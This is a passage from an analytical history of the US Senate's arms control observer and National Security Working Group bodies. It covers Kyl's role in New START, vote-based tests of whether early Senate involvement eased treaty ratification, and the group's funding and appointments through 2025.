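The two senators met both delegations, as Feinstein described a year later in a speech in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). They met at some length with Gottemoeller and officials from the Defense and Energy departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Several of the Americans had worked on START I or the INF Treaty. Some had carried out inspections in Russia, and others had been responsible for hosting Russian inspectors at American bases. The senators also met the Russian delegation two or three times. Anatoly Antonov led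 the delegation, which included officers from the rocket forces, the navy and the air force.

At these meetings, Feinstein repeated the warning that observers had been giving since 1985. She told both delegations that it would be difficult to find 67 votes in the Senate for a resolution saying the sky is blue, and that an arms treaty would need strong monitoring provisions. Over a long lunch, she explained to Antonov that she would have to assure her colleagues in the Senate that American intelligence agencies could monitor Russian compliance, and she believed he understood. When she later told this story, she was urging the Senate to approve the treaty and could say that the monitoring was adequate. She did not claim that the lunch had changed any provision, and a delegation full of former inspectors would already have known that inspections mattered.

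Under the group's rules, the two senators filed a joint classified memorandum on the 2009 trip with the Office of Senate Security, where members of the group and one designated aide each could read it. Kyl also wrote his own memo, dated 23 November, to the group's Republican members. In 1985, by contrast, the observers had submitted a single report to the whole Senate.

Kyl had given the Senate an unclassified version of his findings on 21 November. He praised Gottemoeller as highly capable and a gracious host, then attacked the administration's handling of the negotiation. He said he had learned from talks with both delegations that they had barely discussed what would happen between 5 December, when START I expired, and the day a new treaty took effect. "This borders on malpractice," he told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate had taken nine months after signature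 to approve the very short Moscow Treaty and 14 months to approve START I, so the negotiators must have known for months that they would need an interim arrangement.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jon Kyl vs. Jon Kyl on New START* (2009) answered Kyl within days. Officials had said, without giving details, that the two governments were negotiating a bridging agreement alongside the treaty. Later events supported Kyl's warning more than this reply. Feinstein, a supporter of the treaty, told the Senate in December 2010 that there had been no inspections for over a year and that the United States had "essentially gone black" on Russian forces.

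### What Kyl said he wanted

Kyl made most of his demands before he went to Geneva, in speeches on 8 June and 19 October, and the visit gave him new evidence for them. He said throughout that he had an open mind and hoped he could support the treaty. His concerns were verification, missile defence and the condition of American nuclear weapons.

Kyl thought the administration's main aim should have been to preserve the inspections and data exchanges of START I, but that it had first sought cuts that would show progress towards Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In October he cited a State Department letter as evidence, quoting it in the Congressional Record. According to the letter, after seven rounds of talks Russia had not fully explained what it meant by "strategic delivery vehicle" or "associated warheads", the things the treaty was supposed to limit, and Russia had not said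 enough about verification for the Americans to judge its approach.

Kyl also questioned Russia's compliance with START I. He put into the *Record* part of a 2005 State Department compliance report that listed several unresolved complaints. Russia had, for example, prevented inspectors from confirming that certain missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty assumed. Kyl asked why the Senate should approve a new treaty when the administration was not enforcing the old one. The report also found that Russia was within START I's main limits and had resolved one of the complaints.

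A particular worry was the RS-24, a new Russian missile that could be moved by road and carried several warheads. American monitors had watched the gates of the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built such missiles, since 1995, and they would have to leave when START I expired. A reply to Kyl published by the Carnegie Endowment (2009) pointed out that the Bush administration had agreed in 2008 to end this monitoring. A news article that Kyl himself put in the *Record* quoted a former inspector who said that months could go by without a missile to inspect. New START left out the monitors, and Russia would instead give 48 hours' notice before a missile left a factory and mark every missile with its own code.

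Kyl's critics accused him of inconsistency. In 2003 he had called the Moscow Treaty "a masterstroke", praised its lack of monitoring provisions, and voted against Kerry's attempt to add some. He had a partial answer, because he had said in June that START I's provisions "undergird the Moscow Treaty", which could rely on START I's inspections only while they lasted. But he does not seem to have pressed the Bush administration to extend START I in 2007 and 2008, when that would have been easier.

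Russia wanted the treaty to restrict American missile defences, as the Soviet Union had in Geneva in 1985. Kyl told the Senate in October that any limit on missile defence, or on long-range weapons with non-nuclear warheads, would be a "deal breaker". He kept repeating this position while the treaty was being negotiated, and administration officials could not have misunderstood it. He suspected that the administration had already made one concession by dropping a planned missile defence site in Poland and the Czech Republic. In February 2010 he, John McCain and Joe Lieberman wrote to Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, about reports that Russia would claim a right to leave the treaty over American missile defences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kyl Tries to Make Something out of Nothing on New START* (2010) argued that there was little to worry about.

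Kyl's most expensive demand concerned the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The United States had stopped testing its weapons in the early 1990s on the understanding that scientists would keep them reliable by other means, and he argued that Congress had not paid for this work. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had called the long-term outlook for the weapons "bleak" in 2008. The director of the Los Alamos laboratory said that its purchasing power had fallen by more than half a billion dollars in five years. The Energy Department's plant at Oak Ridge had struggled for years to make a classified component of the W76, the main submarine warhead, because its staff no longer knew how.

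The United States kept a large reserve of warheads in storage in case a whole type failed. Kyl argued that if a treaty reduced the number of weapons, the country would have to be surer of those that remained. He wanted a plan of about ten years to extend the lives of two existing warheads, fund a modern warhead, and build new plutonium and uranium facilities. He took most of the list from a bipartisan commission led by the former defence secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger. The administration would have to send the plan to the Senate no later than the treaty, and include money for the plan's first year in the next budget.

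On 15 December 2009 all 40 Republican senators and Lieberman, an independent, wrote to Obama that further reductions could not be in the national interest without "a significant program to modernize our nuclear deterrent", according to the Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. Their list of projects closely followed Kyl's October speech. Lugar, the treaty's strongest Republican supporter, also signed the letter. Since 34 senators can block a treaty, the administration learned nearly four months before the treaty was signed that it could not expect approval without a serious offer on the weapons complex.

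In November Kyl said that a simple five-year extension of START I would have served the United States very well, and he begged the administration not to bargain against "an artificial deadline". Obama was due in Oslo on 10 December to receive the Nobel Peace Prize, and Kyl feared that Russia would extract concessions from a president who wanted a treaty to show there. Lewis, who had called for an extension for years, thought that it was too late and that proposing one then would end the talks. The two governments missed the December deadline and kept negotiating. Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010 (Brookings 2010). The treaty itself was 17 pages long, with a much longer protocol and annexes.

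### Two accounts of the same meetings

In his 2013 speech, Levin said that members "asked a great number of questions, received answers at a number of meetings" and advised the administration throughout. He said this let the administration respond to their concerns early and avoid trouble when the treaty reached the Senate, which he called the main purpose of the original Observer Group. Levin had chaired some of the meetings and was defending the group's budget that day, so he had reason to describe them favourably.

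An unnamed congressional aide told Roth in April 2013 that Kyl made no real use of the group and treated it as "just a tool to stop the policy". According to the aide, Kyl asked hard questions to find weak points he could attack in front of his colleagues, and no answer would have satisfied him. Roth agrees, and compares the group to a courtroom in which the treaty was on trial. He believes that Kyl raised missile defence and the weapons complex, which Roth considers side issues, to slow everything down and keep the administration from returning to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Kyl had helped to defeat in 1999.

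The two accounts agree that senators asked many questions in the meetings and that officials answered them. They differ over what Kyl did with the answers, and the public record gives some support to each side. Kyl complained that officials did not reply properly. In August 2009 he and several colleagues had written to Gottemoeller about what would follow START I's expiry, and he said that the State Department's October answer ignored the question. That exchange does not fit Levin's account of questions promptly answered, though officials may have said more in private.

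The aide's claim that nothing would have satisfied Kyl is harder to accept as it stands. His demands were specific, he made them early, and every Republican signed the one about the weapons complex. A senator who wanted only to stop the treaty would have had less reason to tell the administration nearly a year in advance what he wanted in return for supporting it. He may still have expected that his demands would not be met, and one anonymous interview is not enough to establish what he intended. *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (Collina, 2010) reported that White House talks with Kyl broke down in November 2010 after he said there was no time left that year for a vote. Obama pressed on without him, and the Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 to 26.

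Even a hostile member could be useful to the treaty's supporters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) acknowledges that Kyl used the group for his own political goals, but adds that he also used it to establish himself among Republicans as knowledgeable about nuclear policy. By bargaining with him over the stockpile, the treaty's supporters showed other Republicans that they took it seriously. The paper recommends that party leaders choose members who are "serious about the process". This might not have kept Kyl out, since few senators had prepared as thoroughly.

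### Opening the meetings

Roth reports that Senate staff tried to keep Kyl from disrupting the meetings by opening them to every member of the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. They also made sure that a senior Democrat, either Kerry or Levin, was always in the chair to answer any objection immediately.

About half of those invited came, which Roth considers good attendance. The two committees had some 40 members between them, so a typical meeting may have drawn around 20 senators, as many as the whole Working Group had when Lott and Daschle announced it in 1999. Roth found that the senators who took part took the meetings seriously and left better informed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that senators had taken the Working Group less seriously than the old Observer Group, and that this was partly why Kyl could use it as he did. Committee hearings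 are often poorly attended, so 50 percent attendance at a closed briefing on an unsigned treaty supports Roth's view more than the Center's.

The larger meetings were less intimate, though neither Levin nor Roth dwells on this drawback. The observers of the 1980s had relied on confidential exchanges in which a negotiator could try out an idea and a senator could say what he might accept. People are less likely to do either in front of 20 senators, with a known opponent among them taking notes. Attendance could also vary from one briefing to the next, so fewer senators could have built up the detailed knowledge that the group's founders had wanted. Access to the joint memorandum from Geneva remained limited to the group's members and their designated aides.

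Opening the meetings also upset the balance between the parties. Levin praised the group for having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so that neither side controlled it. The two committees had Democratic majorities, so Republicans were outnumbered at the meetings once committee members joined. This made it easier to answer Kyl but harder to present the group as bipartisan.

The staff's effort to contain Kyl may not have worked. According to the aide, he attacked the treaty at these meetings because "he wanted his colleagues to see it", and the staff had roughly doubled the number of colleagues who could see him do it.

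## Whether early involvement eased ratification

The founders of the Observer Group expected treaties to pass more easily if some of the senators voting on them had followed the talks. Annenberg Classroom says without qualification that this happened with the INF Treaty. In his history for the Federation of American Scientists, Roth gives the group some of the credit but says its influence is hard to demonstrate, because it was busiest when both parties thought arms control vital.

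The claim joins four steps, and each would leave its own kind of evidence:

1. Observers learn the subject. Their questions and speeches would show a grasp of detail that comparable senators lacked.
2. They raise objections while negotiators can still change the text. A draft, a cable or a negotiator's memoir would show a provision changing after a senator complained, and the Senate would have fewer objections left to settle after the signing.
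3. They come to feel that the treaty is partly their own work. They would vote for it more often than senators of similar views who had stayed at home.
4. They persuade their colleagues. Undecided senators would give an observer's judgement as a reason for their vote.

There is fairly good evidence that senators learned from early involvement, though much of it only describes the group's efforts. On 30 September 1992, the day before the START I vote, Lugar put a list of the group's activities into the *Congressional Record*, which the Congressional Research Service says ran to about five pages. Roth found that senators left the New START briefings better informed. But a well-informed senator can still oppose a treaty, so learning alone would not make approval easier.

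### The votes

The table covers the main arms control votes from the INF Treaty to New START. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so the number needed varies with attendance. The totals for conventional forces and START I come from the U.S. Senate, the START II total from Voteview, and the Moscow Treaty total from Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043*.

| Treaty and year of vote | Vote | Needed | President's party | Senate majority | Observers during the talks |
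|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF (1988) | 93–5 | 66 | Republican | Democratic | Active |
| Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions (1990) | 98–0 | 66 | Republican | Democratic | Planned to visit the talks on verification |
| Conventional forces in Europe (1991) | 90–4 | 63 | Republican | Democratic | Planned to visit |
| START I (1992) | 93–6 | 66 | Republican | Democratic | Active |
| START II (1996) | 87–4 | 61 | Democratic; a Republican signed it | Republican | Unclear |
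| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 74–26 | 67 | Democratic; signed under a Republican | Republican | Planned to visit |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1999) | 48–51 | 66 | Democratic | Republican | Little sign of activity |
| Moscow Treaty (2003) | 95–0 | 64 | Republican | Republican | Almost none |
| New START (2010) | 71–26 | 65 | Democratic | Democratic | Active |

Support for a treaty did not consistently rise or fall with the observers' activity. Observers were most active during the talks on INF, START I and New START, which won 95, 94 and 73 percent of the votes cast. They did little during the talks on the comprehensive test ban, which the Senate rejected, or the Moscow Treaty, which it approved unanimously. The president's party is a better predictor of support. Agreements voted on under Republican presidents won 97 percent of the votes cast, and those voted on under Democrats won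 72 percent.

Large majorities were common before the Observer Group existed, and several earlier treaties did about as well as the ones it observed. The Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, by 88 to 0 in 1967, and the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972. In November 1979, while SALT II was in serious trouble, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a treaty against altering the environment as a weapon of war.

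The final vote is a crude measure, since party leaders seldom bring up a treaty that they expect to lose. The comprehensive test ban was an exception, and Bower (2008) notes that people considered its rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. More often, a treaty in trouble remains pending, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its terms. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that floor time and political capital are scarce, so politicians must value a treaty more than the other uses of that time and capital.

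START II was delayed partly by a dispute that observers' knowledge of the treaty could not have resolved. The Foreign Relations Committee put the treaty aside until START I took effect in December 1994. Helms then delayed the committee's vote for most of 1995 while he argued with the Clinton administration about reorganising the State Department. When the committee voted, it approved the treaty by 18 to 0.

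### How the original observers voted

Roth cites the observers' own votes as evidence, writing that every original member voted for the INF Treaty and that all the group's senators voted for START I. Both claims are wrong because one of the first ten members he lists voted for neither treaty.

Malcolm Wallop voted against both treaties. The Los Angeles Times named him among the five opponents of the INF Treaty, with Jesse Helms, Steve Symms, Gordon Humphrey and Ernest Hollings, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists him among the six opponents of START I. Al Gore, who was running for vice-president that autumn, did not vote on START I. Nine of the ten therefore voted for the INF Treaty and eight for START I. Dole and Byrd, the two ex officio members, voted for both.

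Wallop voted against the INF Treaty and also tried to amend it. On 23 May 1988 he proposed barring both sides from producing any missile stage that looked like, or could replace, a stage of a banned missile. Claiborne Pell, another of the original observers, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Senate agreed by 68 to 26, according to Voteview. A memo in the CIA's *Breakfast with Senator Malcolm Wallop and William Geimer, President, Jamestown Foundation* describes Wallop as "particularly active now on arms control and the INF Treaty". In one speech he alleged that senior officials had pressured intelligence analysts to change their estimates of how many missiles the treaty covered.

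Wallop was still fighting four years later, when the Senate rejected an amendment he had proposed to START I on 30 September 1992, according to the Senate's list of votes for that year. Around the same time, the Los Angeles Times reported, the Senate voted 87 to 6 to end a filibuster by a few conservative Republicans and 83 to 16 against delaying the treaty's entry into force. Wallop plainly knew the subject, although some of his knowledge must have come from his earlier service on the Intelligence Committee. Access to the talks had not made him more favorable to their results.

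Even if Roth's claim of a unanimous group had been true, it would have been weak evidence that early involvement eased ratification. Only 5 of the 98 senators who voted on the INF Treaty opposed it, so there was a 58 percent chance that ten of them picked at random had all voted yes. For START I, the chance was about half.

In 1999 the original observers split along party lines over the comprehensive test ban. Lugar, Don Nickles, Ted Stevens and John Warner, the four Republicans from the 1985 group who were still in the Senate, all voted against it. Edward Kennedy and Daniel Patrick Moynihan voted for it, and Byrd answered "present". Their shared experience in Geneva did not lead these senators to agree on a treaty that a Democratic president had signed.

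### Taking the observers' votes away

The INF Treaty had enough support to pass without the observers' own votes. It received 93 of the 98 votes cast and needed 66 for a two-thirds majority, so 28 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. Nine of the ten original observers voted in favour. If they had voted against it, the treaty would still have received 84 votes, 18 more than necessary. If Dole, Byrd and Dan Quayle, who joined the group in 1987, had also voted against it, it would have received 81.

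New START was much closer. It needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and received 71. Thirteen of those came from Republicans, four of whom Roth counts as members of the Working Group: Lugar, Thad Cochran, Bob Corker of Tennessee and George Voinovich of Ohio. If all four had voted no, the treaty would still have passed with 67 votes. Three more defections would have defeated it, and without any Republican votes it would have had 58.

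Neither treaty, then, depended on the votes of the observers being tested. If following the talks affected the result, it must have been by changing what the negotiators agreed to or how senators outside the group voted.

### Changes to the treaties

The Senate attached more conditions to arms control treaties after it began sending observers to the talks, which suggests that the observers had not settled its objections in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate approved most postwar arms control treaties before the mid-1980s without formal conditions. From then through the 1990s, it attached significant conditions to every major treaty it approved. It attached six conditions and four declarations to the conventional forces treaty, eight and six to START I, eight and twelve to START II, and 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

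The conditions the Senate attached to these treaties do not support the idea that early advice resolved its concerns, but they do not prove that the observers failed either. The treaties had become longer and more technical, so there was more to attach conditions to. The INF Treaty's main condition came from the dispute over the ABM Treaty, which was not under negotiation. The Soviet Union broke up around the time of the votes on conventional forces and START I, and several conditions dealt with the new states, a problem nobody observing the talks in 1989 could have raised. Many conditions also governed the president's future conduct and required nothing of the other government.

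There is little direct evidence that early Senate involvement changed a treaty provision. The best example is Nunn and Warner's 1990 warning to Bush about missiles with multiple warheads, which they had the authority to give as leaders of the Armed Services Committee.

Senators could also change a treaty after it was signed. Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on the Panama Canal in September 1977, and Senate hearings raised doubts about American rights under them. The two leaders met again in October and issued a joint statement clarifying those rights. Byrd, Howard Baker and other senators visited Panama and discussed possible modifications, and the Senate added the statement to the text through two amendments. It approved the first treaty in March 1978 by 68 to 32, one vote more than it needed. These late objections worked because only one other government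 had to agree, and it was willing to. Raising objections before signature matters much more when the other side is less willing or when more than a hundred governments are involved.

### Ownership

The closest academic test of the ownership idea concerns diplomats rather than legislators. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and measured each country's participation in the talks by the size of its delegation. Countries that participated more were more likely to sign, but participation did not lead to prompt ratification.

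Their explanation of the first result resembles what the founders of the Observer Group hoped for. Diplomats who help write a text take pride in it, and after months of trading concessions they feel some obligation to one another. The deputy head of the Brazilian delegation to the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms, recalled that Brazil was happy to see an article that repeated its instructions almost word for word. But diplomats have little influence once a treaty goes home, where legislators, opposition parties and interest groups, who took no part in the negotiations, decide whether it is ratified.

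Senators who observed the talks would also vote on the treaty, so any attachment they formed to it could have affected their votes. That attachment was probably weaker than a diplomat's, because the observers drafted nothing and traded no concessions. The idea that people grow attached to a treaty they help negotiate fits the members of Congress who wrote parts of the United Nations Charter much better. Elsig and Milewicz also suggest that diplomats' attachment to a text can keep them from seeing obstacles at home. Observers could help negotiators by pointing out those obstacles, even if they never came to like the treaty.

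### Persuasion and the president's party

A senator's recommendation carries more weight with colleagues when they know he would not recommend a bad deal. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, models this formally. In the model, the president and an "endorser", a senator with expertise, both know whether the other country is likely to comply with a treaty. The senator whose vote decides ratification does not know, and has to judge from the positions the other two take.

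In the model, a person's satisfaction with the country's military spending is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f), where m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its forces and f is the other country's share. The first term is the share left for everything else. The second is the benefit of relative military strength, and g is larger for hawks, who care more about that strength.

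Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that both countries spend 25 percent and that a treaty would cut both to 15 percent.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk (g = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

A dove prefers a treaty even if the other country cheats, because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway. An undecided senator therefore learns nothing when a dovish president calls a treaty safe. A hawk gains from a treaty if the other country complies and loses if it cheats, so his support is a sign that he expects compliance.

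A dovish president can still succeed by winning a hawkish senator's endorsement, usually in exchange for more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and her colleagues call this cost the "ratification premium". The endorsement remains believable even if everyone knows about the bargain, as long as the senator is hawkish enough.

The model suggests that it was better to recruit hawks such as Warner and Nunn to the Observer Group than senators who already favoured arms control. But a hawk who understands a treaty well, and whom colleagues trust on the subject, can demand more concessions for his support. Following the talks could therefore make such a senator both more useful to the president and harder to win over. Kyl's demands over the nuclear weapons complex fit this pattern. The model does not require an observer group, however, since its endorsers can get their expertise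 from the Armed Services or Foreign Relations committees.

There is some evidence that observers tried to persuade other senators. *U.S. in Final Push to Endorse New START* (The Moscow Times, 2010) reports that Lugar offered a plan to meet his fellow Republicans' objections in September 2010, days before the Foreign Relations Committee voted on the treaty. Democrats then needed at least eight Republican votes. Lugar had been an observer since 1985, and the founders had hoped observers would do this kind of work. But he was also the committee's senior Republican, and would surely have been asked for his opinion even if he had never been to Geneva.

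The model also implies that Republican presidents find it easier to get arms control treaties approved, which is the strongest alternative to the founders' explanation. Kreps and her colleagues compare Nixon's SALT agreements with Carter's, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Obama's New START. In both pairs the Republican had no trouble, while the Democrat had to make large concessions. This would explain most of the Observer Group's success, because the votes on INF, the 1990 test ban treaties, conventional forces and START I took place under Reagan and George H. W. Bush.

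A Republican president's signature did not always keep opposition to a treaty low. George H. W. Bush's administration signed both START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and both came to a vote under Clinton. Only four senators voted against START II, but 26 voted against the convention. The convention also extended inspections and reporting requirements to the ordinary chemical industry, which gave senators grounds to object regardless of who had signed it.

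### The Cold War, polarisation and the choice of members

The end of the Cold War is another possible reason for the large majorities. Two agreements from those years provide a rough test because neither concerned arms control and no observer group followed them. In October 1990 the Senate approved the treaty that settled Germany's status after reunification by 98 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 101st Congress* (1990). In September 1991 it approved a maritime boundary with the Soviet Union by 86 to 6, according to Voteview (1991). Those margins were similar to those for the conventional forces treaty and START I, which suggests that senators were ready to approve most of what the two governments agreed on.

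The test is imperfect because senators had some involvement before the votes, through hearings, legislation and private advice. They had pressed for both agreements to be submitted to them as treaties, and the executive branch would probably have made the agreements on its own authority otherwise.

The INF vote came earlier, in May 1988, when the Soviet Union was still a rival. Domestic politics better explains that vote. It was an election year, and a member of the American delegation recalled in The Foreign Service Journal that both parties wanted the treaty. Republicans could present it as a result of Reagan's military spending. The Los Angeles Times reported that as many as 90 senators had expressed solid support before the vote.

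Polarisation may explain why later treaties did worse. Roth thinks that Republicans have become far more sceptical of binding international commitments and that arms control has lost prestige in both parties. In December 2012 Bob Dole, a former Republican leader, came to the Senate floor to support a United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people. The vote was 61 to 38 in favour, short of the two-thirds required. Dole could not win over enough of his own party even though the treaty was modelled largely on existing American law, so a senator who had observed arms control negotiations would probably have done no better.

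Polarisation also makes New START harder to judge. The treaty won fewer votes than the INF Treaty, but it faced a more hostile Senate, and the briefings may have prevented a lower total. The vote count cannot show whether the briefings helped, because nobody knows how many Republicans would have supported the treaty without them.

The way observers were selected makes it hard to judge the group's effect from their votes. Party leaders chose them, and senators who volunteer to spend their recess at arms talks are likely to think such talks are worthwhile. In 1985 the leaders picked people with very different views, which makes the group a fairer test than most. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation advises picking members who are serious about the process. That might produce a more useful group, but its members' votes would show even less about whether observing had changed their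 minds.

Senators can attend negotiations because they already support an agreement. Ten senators, all Democrats, went to part of the 2015 Paris climate conference to show their backing, according to *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements*. Hagel, by contrast, went to Kyoto as an opponent.

Other research on treaty votes has examined the influence of constituents. *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* measures constituents' opinions directly, and cites earlier studies that relied on the economic benefits to a state or on how vulnerable a senator was at the next election. Voters may have had little influence on the New START vote, since 83 percent of respondents in a December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps and her colleagues had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

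### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The Moscow Treaty is hard to reconcile with the founders' claim, because the Senate approved it unanimously after almost no involvement in the talks. Kyl, Lugar, Nickles and Stevens all voted for it, according to the U.S. Senate's roll call. But the treaty was short and made cuts that Bush had already planned, so senators may have had little to object to. Observers might still be useful for a long, technical treaty with an adversary, where senators have more to learn and more provisions to dislike.

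Senators could follow the New START negotiations from early on, but the treaty attracted more opposition than any other nuclear treaty the Senate approved after 1985. Kyl, who had used his access more than anyone, voted against it. Kreps and her colleagues conclude that Obama won approval by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Even without the Working Group, he would have known from Kyl's floor speeches and the Republicans' letter that they wanted this in return for approval.

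Membership of the group does not seem to explain which Republicans voted for the treaty. If the group still had ten Republicans, as it did in 1999, four of them supported the treaty, compared with nine of the other 32 Republicans. One or two different votes would have erased that gap. Corker, one of the four, represented Tennessee, where the modernisation plan included a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Lamar Alexander, the state's other Republican senator, also voted for the treaty, though he was not among the Working Group members on Roth's list.

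## 2011 to 2026: appointments, funding and calls for revival

On 22 December 2010, the day it approved New START, the Senate extended the Working Group's authority for two years. According to the U.S. Senate's *Extending the authority for the Senate National Security Working Group* (2010), Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, sponsored the extension with his Republican counterpart, Mitch McConnell, and with Kerry and Kyl, who had just been on opposite sides of the treaty debate. Nobody objected or asked for a debate. The Congressional Record's *Senate National Security Working Group* (2010) lists similar resolutions every two years from 2000 to 2008.

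### Rand Paul's amendment

The extension expired at the end of 2012. On 5 March 2013 the Senate took up S. Res. 64, which set its committees' budgets for the next seven months. One section "reconstituted" the Working Group until the end of 2016. That wording suggests the group's authority had lapsed over the winter. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, offered an amendment to eliminate the group's funding.

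Paul spoke during the sequester, when automatic spending cuts were in effect across the federal government. In the Congressional Record he put the group's cost at $700,000 a year, or $2.8 million in all. He said that no public record showed the group meeting in the previous three years or listed its employees and their pay, although the names and salaries of his own staff were public. He also thought the group redundant because the Foreign Relations Committee, on which he sat, already had dozens of employees and was responsible for considering treaties.

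Levin based his defence of the group on the New START briefings. He did not name a meeting held since the treaty, which would have answered Paul directly, but he said he expected preliminary negotiations that year and wanted the group to be able to pave the way for them.

The Senate rejected the amendment by 53 to 44. Republicans favoured it by 32 to 13, and 12 Democrats joined them. Corker, a member of the group during the New START talks, voted for it, as did Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who later joined the group. McConnell and Reid both voted against it. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on arms control, because the amendment's stated purpose was to end extra staff funding "available only to a limited number of Senators", and many senators without that funding may have supported it for that reason alone.

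Paul's amendment struck out the clauses that funded the group's staff and expenses but left the group, its members and its duties in place, though the University of Maryland's *Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Security* described it as an attempt to eliminate the group.

### What S. Res. 64 provides

*Senate Resolution 64* (2013), printed in full in the Congressional Record, lets members act as official observers on the same three subjects as in 1999: weapons, missile defences and export controls. It also makes the group a forum for discussing security issues that fall to several committees. The group must hold regular meetings and keep records of them, but it need not publish the records, so Paul's complaint did not show that the group had broken its rules.

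Each party has ten of the twenty places. The majority leader appoints four co-chairmen and five other members, the minority leader appoints three co-chairmen and six others, and both leaders are also members. The resolution does not reserve places for the heads of particular committees. It requires the Senate to print the appointments in the *Congressional Record*.

The group could spend up to $500,000 a year, excluding foreign travel, the same limit as in 1999. Almost all of this was for staff. The two administrative co-chairmen had up to $100,000 each for themselves and their aides, and the other five co-chairmen had up to $60,000 each. These limits add up to the full $500,000. The two party leaders shared another $200,000 for their own aides. An aide could stay on the payroll of a senator or committee and the group could repay the cost, which helps explain why Paul could not find a list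 of the group's employees.

Foreign travel needs the approval of both party leaders, so either can block a trip. Only the group's own staff, with the right clearances, may attend its official activities abroad or see classified material there. These rules protect confidentiality better than the open meetings held in Washington in 2009 and 2010 did.

### Whether the group still has legal authority

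Under S. Res. 64, the provisions on the Working Group were to remain in effect until 31 December 2016. The Senate's first committee budget resolution after that date, *S. Res. 62* (2017), has no section on the group. Yet the Senate was still appointing members under S. Res. 64 in April 2025.

The Senate may have extended the group in a separate resolution, as it had done many times before, or it may have gone on appointing members under a provision that had expired. The notice of the 2025 appointments slightly favours the second possibility, because it cites S. Res. 64 without mentioning any later change, but cites both the original law and an amendment for another body, a commission on China. This is weak evidence, since clerks may repeat the wording of earlier notices. The notice also does not show whether the group still receives its $700,000.

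The Senate has never voted to abolish the Working Group, and party leaders still treat it as an existing body. If its authority did expire, the Senate could restore it with a short resolution, as it did with S. Res. 64 in 2013, without needing approval from the House or the president.

### The members appointed in 2025

The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, made his party's appointments for the 2025–26 Congress on 9 April 2025. The Congressional Record's *Appointments* lists Jack Reed of Rhode Island as administrative co-chairman, and Richard Durbin and Tammy Duckworth, both of Illinois, as the other co-chairs. The other members are Raphael Warnock of Georgia, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff of California, Jeanne Shaheen, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Ruben Gallego of Arizona. With Schumer, they fill the minority's ten places as S. Res. 64 prescribes. The other ten places go to Republicans, and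 their leader, John Thune, appoints nine of them.

Two of the appointees issued statements. Schiff promised to work on nuclear proliferation and "rising autocracy", and mentioned the spread of powerful new technologies. His office's *Sen. Schiff Appointed to U.S. Senate’s National Security Working Group* (2025) also says the group began as observers of nuclear talks, and credits his predecessor, Feinstein, with leading its work on New START. That credit is generous, since Levin and Kerry had led the meetings, although she was one of only two senators who visited the talks.

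Padilla had taken Feinstein's place in the group after she died in 2023. *Padilla Appointed to Senate National Security Working Group*, a statement from his office, says he will use his new term to advance technologies important to national security, and describes his work on a separate commission on biotechnology. It mentions China, Russia and human rights, but not treaties, negotiations or the fact that the group's members can be official observers at arms talks.

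Neither senator mentioned a meeting, trip or report by the group after New START, and there appears to be no public record of any since 2011. The group may have held closed briefings, since it deals with classified matters and need not announce them. But the 1985 observers also dealt with classified matters, and within months they had produced press statements, speeches and a 14-page public report.

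### Why the group fell quiet

The group has been dormant mainly because the United States and Russia stopped negotiating treaties of the kind it was created to follow. New START had a ten-year term and allowed the two presidents to extend it once, by up to five years, without another Senate vote. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin did so in 2021. The group's earlier history fits this explanation, since it was also dormant under George W. Bush and revived when Obama opened talks.

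But some negotiations within its mandate took place. In the weeks after the vote on Paul's amendment, governments finished the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international sales of conventional weapons. The Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining it. From 2013 to 2015 the Obama administration negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the most contested arms negotiation of the decade. Obama did not treat the resulting agreement as an Article II treaty. Corker, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, sponsored a bill to give Congress time to review the agreement, and the Senate passed the bill 98 to 1. The Working Group is not known to have played a part in either case. Senators who cared about these talks used votes, committees and legislation, which gave them more power than an observer has.

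The loss of experienced members made a revival less likely. The University of Maryland noted in 2013 that Kerry, Kyl and Lugar had all left the Senate, and that Lugar had been the last of the original observers still in office. It saw the Working Group as a way to preserve what senators knew about nuclear weapons, but that could work only if the group met often enough for new members to learn from old ones. Levin left in January 2015 and Feinstein died in 2023, so little firsthand knowledge of the New START briefings remains among the Democrats appointed in 2025, though Reed, Durbin and Shaheen were already in the Senate when the briefings took place.

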